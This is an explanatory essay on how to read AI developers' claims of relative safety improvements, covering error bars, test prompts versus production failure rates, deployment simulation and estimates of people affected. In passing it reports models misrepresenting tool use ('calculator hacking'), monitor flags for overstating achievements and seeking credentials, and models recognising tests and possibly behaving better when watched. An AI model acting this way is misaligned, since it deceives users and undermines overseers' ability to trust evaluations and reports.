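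Anthropic reported that its main test had 123 cases and that the success rate fell from 23.6% to 11.2%. The first rate matches 29 of 123 cases, but no whole number of cases gives the second, since 13 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%. Anthropic must have used another denominator, perhaps because it ran some cases more than once.

A rate of zero also applies only to the attacks tested. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack on the company's first such test succeeded against three newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic then replaced that test with one that used stronger attacks. Of the attacks that reached Opus 5, one of the three models, 3.8% succeeded before Anthropic added further safeguards.

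If both models score zero, there is no relative reduction to report. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures. The researchers could put an upper limit on each rate, about 0.15% by the rule of three, but couldn't tell whether further training had made failures rarer. They propose to reverse the change that training made to the model's output scores, which makes the failure more common, then measure the higher rate and work back to the original one.

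### How wide the interval around a ratio is

Small counts make ratios very uncertain. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with its recommended policy and 1 in 72 without it. The second rate is 83% lower than the first, almost the same as GPT-4's 82%. The usual way to put an interval around a ratio of two rates is to work with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is

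√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of failures and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of cases. The calculation for 1 in 72 against 6 in 72 is:

- ratio of the rates: 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17
- standard error: √(1 − 1/72 + 1/6 − 1/72) = 1.07
- margin: e^(1.96 × 1.07) = 8.1
- 95% interval for the ratio: 0.17 ÷ 8.1 to 0.17 × 8.1, or 0.02 to 1.35

The data are compatible with anything from a 98% reduction to a 35% increase. The formula is rough when one of the counts is 1, but a better one wouldn't support the claim either. For the difference, *PresenceBench* gives an interval of −0.6 to +15.7 points, which also includes zero, and it does not claim that the policy affects safety. With ten times as many cases and the same rates, the reduction would still be 83%, but the interval would run from 68% to 91%.

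The GPT-5 addendum has no sample sizes, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a confidence interval for the 47% reduction in unsafe responses about self-harm. If both versions answered the same prompts once each, the smallest test that could produce the reported scores of 0.874 before the update and 0.933 after it has 119 prompts, with 15 failures before and 8 after. The interval would then run from a 77% reduction to a 21% increase. With ten times as many prompts, it would run from a 31% reduction to a 59% reduction.

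Developers usually leave out the counts. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result of this kind that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, giving an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Even there, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

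Kaur also calculated how many prompts are needed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,700 prompts per model, or 4,700 under a stricter statistical test that looks for changes in either direction. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Guidance on error bars

Developers can calculate these intervals easily because they have the counts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, and comparing two models question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this comparison usually gives a narrower interval than comparing averages. However, it requires the results for each question, which developers seldom publish.

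Miller's basic formula doesn't suit small tests or scores near 0% or 100%, which are common in safety testing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the formula's error bars shrink to zero when a model gets every question right, as though the result were certain. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which are available in standard software.

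Official guidance has started to address this as well. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, requested comments on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov, a news site. A month later, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Launch claims usually imply the second, which has a wider interval.

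These documents are mainly about measuring what models can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says that the number of test items affects statistical power. But it explicitly excludes refusal testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, which together cover most of what a claim like "82% less likely" involves.

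### When no rate can be found

Sometimes neither the announcement nor the card includes an absolute rate. A reader can then, at best, calculate the absolute change under two or three plausible base rates and state the range. This applies to the 53% fall in flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI described the prevalence only as "very low".

A minimum flag rate for the older model can be estimated from the 53% reduction. If both models ran all 54,000 coding tasks in the simulation and each task was flagged at most once, the older model must have had at least 15 flags, or about 0.03%, because no smaller count allows a reduction that rounds to 53%. A generous reading of "very low" puts the maximum at 1%.

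| Assumed base rate | Flags per 100,000 tasks, old model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 470 | 530 |

"Roughly half as many flags" therefore means somewhere between 16 and 530 fewer per 100,000 simulated tasks. At the low end of that range, with 15 flags against 7, the halving is in doubt because the interval for the change runs from an 81% reduction to a 14% increase.

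## Checking whether a reduction on test prompts appears in real use

A reader who knows both failure rates on a test still doesn't know how often users will encounter the failure. Doctors face the same problem when they apply a clinical trial's results to a patient who is healthier or sicker than the people in the trial. Many multiply the trial's relative reduction by the patient's own risk.

Suppose a drug cut the rate of strokes in a trial from 10% to 8%, a relative reduction of 20%. A patient with a 30% risk could then expect it to fall to 24%, and a patient with a 2% risk could expect 1.6%. Doctors often express the benefit as the *number needed to treat*, which is how many people must take the drug to prevent one stroke:

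number needed to treat = 1 ÷ absolute reduction

It is about 17 for patients at 30% risk and 250 for patients at 2% risk.

Readers make the same calculation when they see "82% less likely" on a launch page and assume that users now see 82% fewer failures. The calculation works only if the relative reduction stays about the same when the base rate changes. In medicine it often does, but OpenAI's own data suggest that it does so less reliably for language models.

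### Relative effects in medical trials

Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002), in *Can we individualize the 'number needed to treat'?*, tested the assumption of a constant relative reduction on 55 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool several trials. They compared each trial with the combined result of the others and counted the two as agreeing if the difference was not statistically significant. Across 1,843 comparisons, relative risks and odds ratios agreed at least 82% of the time, even when the patients' base rates differed substantially. Absolute differences agreed only 54–65% of the time. Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, examined 114 other meta-analyses and found that treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefits in the trials with the highest base rates, as they would if the relative reduction were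 constant.

Agreement of 82% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small trial can differ a lot from the others without the difference being statistically significant. Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele questioned the case for relative measures in 2015. As an example of the problem, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* that statistical tests are expected to find inconsistency more often in absolute differences than in odds ratios. The results of Furukawa and colleagues depend on significance tests, so they may have the same bias.

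Zhao and colleagues used 64,929 meta-analyses to estimate how much of the variation between trials was real rather than due to chance. Absolute differences varied more than relative measures in about 40% of the meta-analyses and less in 10–15%. The researchers call this only supporting evidence because their measure of variation is uncertain.

*Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* points out that the two relative measures nearly agree when both risks are below about 10%. Failure rates in ordinary chatbot use are far below that, so a developer's choice between the two makes little difference there.

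However, the medical evidence may not apply to language models. Developers build sets of challenging prompts from cases in which older models failed, but medical researchers don't usually choose patients on the basis that an older drug failed them.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has published figures that allow a direct check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates in production traffic and on OpenAI's challenging prompts for four successive ChatGPT models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

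The main purpose of the paper is to test deployment simulation, a way to forecast failure rates before a model's release:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
4. Have an AI grader check the response for each category of failure. The share that it marks is the forecast.
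5. After release, run the same grader on real responses and compare.

The researchers also search the simulated responses for kinds of misbehaviour that no existing category covers. They simulate only one response per conversation because simulating several didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the other models. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate, unsafe help with self-harm or encouragement of delusions, and nine cover misaligned behaviour and related signs, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last response in each conversation. OpenAI also had results on challenging prompts for nine of the harmful-content categories.

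### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

The table compares the two kinds of result for GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. The rates come from Williams and colleagues, and the percentage changes are calculated from those rates.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Change | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
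| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |
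| Extremism | 0% → 0% | none | 2.0 → 0.8 | −60% |

GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5.1 on the test in all eight categories that had any failures. In real use, the failure rate fell in only five of those categories, and in each by a smaller percentage than on the test. If the rate of hateful responses in real use had fallen by the same 87% as on the test, GPT-5.2's rate would have been 5 per 100,000. The actual rate was 17.8. Applying the test's odds ratio instead would give 4.3.

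The totals differ even more. GPT-5.2's average failure rate over the nine test categories was 5.5%, down from 11.4%, so OpenAI could have announced that the model was "52% less likely" to produce disallowed content. Adding up the nine rates in use gives 233 failures per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.1 and 225 for GPT-5.2, a reduction of 3%. (Some responses may count in more than one category.)

Some of these changes could be due to chance. If OpenAI graded one response in each of about 200,000 conversations per model, the self-harm rates represent about 11 failures for GPT-5.1 and 10 for GPT-5.2. The 95% interval for the change then runs from a 61% reduction to a 114% increase, so the 9% fall is not evidence that the rate changed. For hate, the interval runs from a 30% to a 69% reduction, which excludes the 87% reduction on the test prompts. For sexual content, it runs from a 32% to a 113%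 increase.

The test also poorly predicted which failures are common in real use. On the test, GPT-5.1 failed slightly more often on self-harm prompts than on sexual ones, but in use its sexual failures were about ten times as frequent as self-harm failures. No single factor converts test rates into rates in use, because the test rate was roughly 1,300 times the rate in use for self-harm and 125 times for sexual content.

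A model can pass every test prompt in a category and still fail in use. For non-violent wrongdoing (helping with illegal acts that don't involve physical violence), the failure rate on test prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, a 100% reduction. In use, the rate fell only 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

### Why use can change differently

One explanation is that the conversations changed along with the model. GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 in December 2025, and users may have asked for different things in the weeks that followed. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the patients who get the new drug and those who get the old one come from the same population at the same time.

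In simulations where both models answered conversations from GPT-5.1's period, GPT-5.2 produced sexual content 33% less often than GPT-5.1 (37.8 times per 100,000 against 56.2), close to the 41% reduction on the test. On conversations from its own period, however, GPT-5.2 produced sexual content 100.3 times per 100,000. Its failure rate for violent wrongdoing was also higher on the newer conversations, at 26.2 per 100,000 against 6.2 on the older ones. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been safer than GPT-5.1 on the same conversations, while the conversations people had with it became riskier.

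The model could have partly caused that too. Each conversation includes the model's earlier responses, so a model that starts an explicit story will get more requests to continue it. The gap might also come from the simulation, which OpenAI improved during the study.

Failure rates in production vary even while the same model is in use. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may occur because OpenAI updates the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, during deployment. For the categories that changed most, though, the differences between models were larger than those between weeks.

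Grading errors could also make a real improvement look smaller in use than on a test. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 10 to 5 per 100,000, and the grader wrongly marks one in 10,000 safe responses as a failure. The measured rate would fall from about 20 to 15 per 100,000, so a 50% reduction would look like 25%. On a test where the model fails 10% of the time, the same grading error would hardly matter. Nobody has published the grader's error rate on ordinary traffic, so readers can't tell how much of the difference grading errors explain.

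### How a poor comparator makes a new model look better

The choice of comparator matters as much in production traffic as on a test. These are the rates of hateful responses for all four models:

| Model | On challenging prompts | Per 100,000 responses in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

The rate in use more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. It then fell by 53% with GPT-5.2, which reversed most of the increase but left the rate 56% above GPT-5's. If an announcement compared each model only with the one before it, GPT-5.2 would look like a large improvement, and a reader who had missed the previous release would not know that the problem was still worse than it had been in the autumn.

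GPT-5.2 failed 82% less often than GPT-5 on the challenging prompts, but 56% more often in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 64% less often than GPT-5.1 on the same test, but 3% more often in real use.

The previous model is still a sensible comparison for someone deciding whether to upgrade, because it is the one they are using now. To judge whether a developer's models are getting safer, a reader needs the rates for several releases in a row. The figure "56% more" leaves out the absolute increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which was 6.4 hateful responses per 100,000.

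### How accurate the forecasts were

Three changes of model and nine categories gave 27 chances to predict whether a failure would become more or less common in use. Challenging prompts gave the right direction 16 times and deployment simulation 20 times. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, challenging prompts were right 7 times and deployment simulation 12 times.

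Much of this advantage comes from the three extremism cases. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the challenging prompts predicted no change all three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each as a miss. That is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't reveal an increase. Without those cases, challenging prompts were right in 16 of 24 cases and simulation in 17. For the larger changes, challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9 of 10.

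The stronger argument for simulation is that it forecasts a rate. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their simulation-based forecasts and compared them with those of two simpler methods. The first method converted results on challenging prompts into production rates using the record of earlier models, and simulation beat it in 6 of 9 categories. The second assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Simulation was no better than this overall, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

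The comparison with challenging prompts is less settled than the six wins suggest. The forecasts that OpenAI registered before GPT-5.4's release did not beat the challenging-prompts method by a statistically significant margin. A revised set did, but the researchers made it after the release, though before they had looked at the production results. After they corrected a mistake that had made the challenging-prompts method look worse than it was, the revised set's advantage was still significant, but only just (*p* = 0.047), and they caution against treating it as confirmed.

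The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. GPT-5.2 did so in 11 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A company relying on the simulation could have announced an 85% reduction at launch, when the rate in fact more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which they expect they can fix.

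### What production rates leave out

Even the measured production rates leave out some users and conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all use through the API, which other companies use to build products. People who plan to misuse a model may prefer some of these channels, and the study can't show whether undesirable responses are more common in their conversations.

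Simulation also misses very rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million.

OpenAI defends challenging prompts as stress tests for rare but severe failures, and it uses simulation alongside them. Challenging prompts are also an efficient way to collect failures for researchers to study. At GPT-5.1's rates, 1,000 challenging self-harm prompts would produce about 72 failures, while finding as many in ordinary use would take 1.3 million responses. Someone seeking harmful help from a model will also choose difficult prompts on purpose, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of how well the model resists such attempts.

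Whether results on test prompts or in real use matter more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz cares little whether a determined user can extract hateful statements as long as they are rare in practice, so he welcomes OpenAI's greater emphasis on production traffic. That reasoning wouldn't apply to instructions for making a biological weapon, because one success could be enough to cause serious harm.

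Another weakness of tests written from scratch is that models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from several traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations, so they should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

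### Simulated rates in system cards

OpenAI has started to publish these forecasts at launch. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, an increase "from 0.05% to 0.07%" of responses. It also predicts that disallowed responses about mental health will fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The card gives both rates in the same sentence as the relative change, so a reader can see that the 40% increase amounts to about 20 more failures per 100,000 responses.

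These were the only two statistically significant changes, and OpenAI's threshold was lenient enough that about one category in ten would be expected to pass it by chance even if nothing had changed. The company also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much.

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets all change over time, so comparing rates from different documents is risky. The card forecasts 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 for GPT-5.4. The forecast is 86% lower, but a change in the definition of harassment could account for much of the difference.

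OpenAI gives the counts behind GPT-6 Astra's "roughly half as many flags" in the card's detailed account of the simulation, so the wide range estimated earlier is unnecessary. Out of 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34. Those are rates of 135 and 63 per 100,000 tasks, an absolute reduction of 72 per 100,000. The relative reduction is 53%, with an interval from 30% to 69%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

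"Very low" describes only the serious cases. The monitor also flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating what the model had achieved, in 19.5% of Sol's tasks and 13.6% of Astra's. This relative reduction, 30%, is smaller than the one for serious cases, but the absolute reduction, 5.8 percentage points, is about 80 times as large. But flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

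Astra's reasoning also mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Suspecting a test could have made Astra behave better than it would in real work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

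### Checks by outsiders

Researchers outside a company can't see its production traffic, so they usually respond to a launch claim by running their own test. A week after OpenAI published the "82% less likely" claim, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, released the results of a test that asked GPT-4 to write about 100 false stories, for instance in an article claiming that the Sandy Hook school shooting was staged. PopSci's *OpenAI’s newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories* reports that GPT-3.5 had produced misinformation for 80 of the stories in January 2023, and GPT-4 did so for all 100. NewsGuard also found GPT-4's versions more detailed and convincing, with fewer disclaimers.

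OpenAI's spokesperson didn't dispute these numbers. The company replied that it used human reviewers and automated systems to detect abuse and could suspend or ban users. It also said it was still possible to elicit bad behaviour.

PopSci went too far in suggesting that the results made OpenAI's claim "potentially false". OpenAI's 82% figure applied to its own prompts and its own list of disallowed content, which may not have included false news stories. NewsGuard also chose all 100 stories for the test, so its rates are no better a guide to ordinary use than OpenAI's. The test does show that GPT-4's improvement did not extend to every kind of harmful request.

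Outsiders can approximate real use better with a public dataset of conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the chats. The simulation's predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. With WildChat, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. OpenAI calls the accuracy surprising in a companion post. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses from one that happens once in 100,000, but they can't confirm a claimed reduction of 30%.

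### Weighting test results by prevalence

An outsider could also adjust an existing test for how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on the share of responses that passed or failed. It proposes multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often users make such requests, as in the earlier example, where one request in 1,000 was disallowed.

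To illustrate this, they combined an older Anthropic model's refusal rates on a benchmark with the prevalence of similar requests in WildChat. The last column below is recalculated from their formula, because the published values for violence and sexual content don't follow from it.

| Category | Requests not refused | Such requests per 100,000 | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
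| Self-harm | 2.2% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5,930 | 901 |

The failure rates on the benchmark differ by a factor of about nine, but the estimated failures in use differ by a factor of about 800. The estimates are much more informative than the refusal rates alone because they show which failures users are likely to encounter.

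The adjustment assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of a similar assumption for its challenging prompts. If the failure rate on those prompts also applied to real hateful requests, dividing the rate in use by the rate on the test would give the prevalence of such requests:

- GPT-5: 11.4 ÷ 0.117 = 97 per 100,000
- GPT-5.1: 38.0 ÷ 0.159 = 239
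- GPT-5.2: 17.8 ÷ 0.021 = 848
- GPT-5.4: 39.0 ÷ 0.057 = 684

The new models probably improved faster on the challenging prompts than on users' requests, since hateful requests are unlikely to have become almost nine times as common between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 periods. A benchmark of more typical requests might predict changes in real use better. Still, prevalence weighting is safer for estimating the rough size of a problem than for predicting how much a new model will reduce it.

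## Estimating how many people a reduction affects

A failure rate in real use is not yet a number of people, and not every failure hurts someone. To estimate the harm at stake, a reader has to multiply five quantities:

expected harm per week = weekly users × share of users who meet the risky situation × failure rate in that situation × chance that a failure leads to harm × severity of the harm

"82% less likely" describes only the failure rate. If the other four factors stay the same, the expected harm also falls by 82%, but the number of people spared depends on all five.

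Developers publish some of these factors more readily than others. OpenAI announces how many people use its products each week, and its system cards give failure rates on challenging prompts, but it has rarely said how many users encounter a particular risky situation. The chance and severity of harm are harder to measure, and there is little public evidence on them. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed more of these factors than usual for conversations about mental health, but it left out the failure rate in real use.

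### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card reports a "65-80%" fall in undesired responses after the October 2025 update to ChatGPT, without a breakdown. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the three estimates behind that range. Undesired responses fell by 65% in conversations about psychosis and mania, 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those showing *emotional reliance*, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. A response counts as undesired if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to such conversations. The baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025.

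OpenAI measured the improvement in two other ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated responses from the new model and the older GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations per subject. The last column shows those scores converted to failure rates.

| Subject | In use, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Challenging test, against previous GPT-5 |
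|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | −65% | −39% (n=677) | 73% → 8%, or −89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% (n=630) | 23% → 9%, or −61% |
| Emotional reliance | −80% | −42% (n=507) | 50% → 3%, or −94% |

For self-harm, the reductions of 65%, 52% and 61% differ partly because they use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their 52% doesn't show how much of the improvement GPT-5 had already made by August. The conversations also differ, since the clinicians and the automated grader both judged challenging ones, while OpenAI observed the 65% reduction as the changes reached users. That reduction includes the effect of both the new model and "additional safeguards", such as moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which a test of a single model can't measure.

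The judges are another source of difference. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings, so one clinician would accept some responses that another counts as failures. Their sample was also fairly small. The three values of *n* add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800 model responses" that OpenAI says they reviewed, so the 630 responses probably cover all the models together. If two models each produced half of the 630 and GPT-4o failed on 40% of its share, the 95% interval for the 52% reduction would run from 38% to 63%. With a GPT-4o failure rate of only 10%, the interval would run from about 12% to 73%.

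It is also unclear what the automated test counted. For mental health and emotional reliance, its scores match those in the addendum, where OpenAI defines them as the share of responses free of disallowed content. The blog post describes the same scores as the share of responses that complied with desired behaviour, a higher standard. The self-harm scores match neither of the two self-harm rows in the addendum.

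All nine figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that it was real. OpenAI also deserves some credit for using the estimates closest to what users experienced in its headline, when it could have advertised "up to 94%" from the test.

### From percentages to people

The same post estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

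This supplies the first two factors of the estimate for suicide and self-harm. The third is missing because OpenAI gave only the change in the failure rate in use and neither of its levels. The table shows two possible starting rates, counting one response per user:

| Assumed earlier failure rate | Failures per week before | After a 65% reduction | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120,000 | 42,000 | 78,000 |
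| 1% | 12,000 | 4,200 | 7,800 |

In the first row, ChatGPT still fails 42,000 people a week after the update, more than three times as many as it failed before the update in the second row.

Other figures narrow the range a little. The previous GPT-5 failed on 23% of the challenging self-harm conversations and presumably on a smaller share of ordinary ones, which suggests a ceiling of about 276,000 failures a week. Williams and colleagues measured 5.5 self-harm failures per 100,000 production responses from GPT-5.1 Thinking, which allows a rough check. According to OpenAI's post, about 50 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If all the failures were replies to such messages, the model failed on 11% of them. This compares different models and definitions of failure, so it shows only that a rate of several per cent is plausible.

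### How a small percentage can play down a problem

OpenAI describes conversations that raise these concerns as "extremely rare", which is accurate as a share of all ChatGPT use. But BBC News (2025) quoted Jason Nagata, a professor who studies young adults' use of technology, as saying that even 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users can be many people. Readers may picture a handful of cases when a figure is given as "0.15%" but a crisis when it is given as "1.2 million people".

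The larger number, 1.2 million, counts people in a risky situation, and ChatGPT may respond well to most of them. It also doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone suicidal. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with this many users will have many in distress.

Press reports can also get the counts wrong. Futurism's *By the Numbers* reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The error may have come from adding the suicide and emotional-attachment groups together, which gives 2.4 million. OpenAI warns that these groups overlap, so 2.4 million would be too high even as a count of people in either group.

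### Messages, conversations and users

OpenAI gives each prevalence as a share of users and as a share of messages, and the share of messages is always smaller. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages, and for emotional attachment the shares are 0.15% and 0.03%. The figures differ because a single worrying message in a week is enough to count a user, while the per-message rate divides by all the messages users send. A company that wanted a reassuring number could choose the per-message rate without writing anything false.

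The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. The 0.15% is the share of users with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% is a share of messages that also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore gives only a rough idea of how many such messages each person sends.

That rough idea still shows how much the unit matters. ChatGPT handles about 2 billion prompts a day, according to an article in The Verge, which makes 14 billion a week. If 0.05% of them show signs of suicidal thoughts, that is 7 million messages, or about six for each of the 1.2 million users. Suppose again that the earlier failure rate was 10% and that failures are independent:

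- failures per week: 700,000 before the update, 245,000 after it, a reduction of 65%
- users with at least one failure: 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, before; 1 − 0.965⁶, or 19%, after
- number of such users: about 560,000 before, 230,000 after, a reduction of 59%

At the same failure rate, counting one response per user gave 120,000 failures. The true number of users affected would probably be lower than 560,000, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, but it could be several times 120,000.

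Conversations are a third unit. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations about self-harm that it chose for their difficulty. It doesn't say whether the figure is a share of conversations or of responses. If 95% of responses are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 responses has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure. If 95% of conversations are safe throughout, the chance is 5%.

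The period matters for the same reason. A figure of 1.2 million people a week means 1.2 million a year if the same people have these conversations every week, but about 62 million if they are different people each week. The yearly total is somewhere between the two, and it can't be worked out from the weekly figure alone.

### Errors in counting rare events

All of these numbers depend on an automated system that finds the relevant conversations. OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates, which "may change materially". It compares finding these conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

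This problem is serious for psychosis and mania. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a million messages include 100 real cases. If a detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. More than nine in ten flagged messages will then be mistakes, and the uncorrected prevalence estimate will be about eleven times the true figure. OpenAI doesn't publish its detector's error rates or explain how it corrected for them.

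False alarms distort the estimate of harm less than the estimate of prevalence. If half of the 1.2 million users were false alarms, the true number at risk would be 600,000. But if the model never fails in conversations that only look dangerous, a true failure rate of 10% would be measured as 5%. The two errors cancel, because 1.2 million × 5% and 600,000 × 10% both equal 60,000.

Missed cases don't cancel in this way. If a detector misses a veiled reference to suicide, that conversation is left out of both the prevalence and the failure count. ChatGPT may well miss the same references, and the uncounted conversations would then have a higher failure rate than the ones OpenAI counted.

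### Growth in use

The number of people affected can rise while the failure rate falls. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion in all, compared with ChatGPT's 800 million a year earlier. If prevalence stayed at 0.15%, the number of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent rose from 1.2 million to 1.8 million a week. The failure rate must then fall by a third just to keep the number of failures level:

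required reduction = 1 − old users ÷ new users = 1 − 800/1,200 = 33%

A 65% reduction more than makes up for this growth, but part of the gain disappears. In the example with a 10% starting rate, failures fall from 120,000 to 63,000 a week, a drop of 47.5%. A 39% reduction, the clinicians' figure for psychosis and mania, would leave the number of failures only 8.5% lower if it held in real use. (If the 1.2 billion includes people who use other OpenAI products but not ChatGPT, ChatGPT grew by less and these offsets are too large.)

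New users may also differ from existing ones. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites an earlier OpenAI statement that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The share of users in distress may be different in the lowest-income countries, and so may the help that ChatGPT can direct them to.

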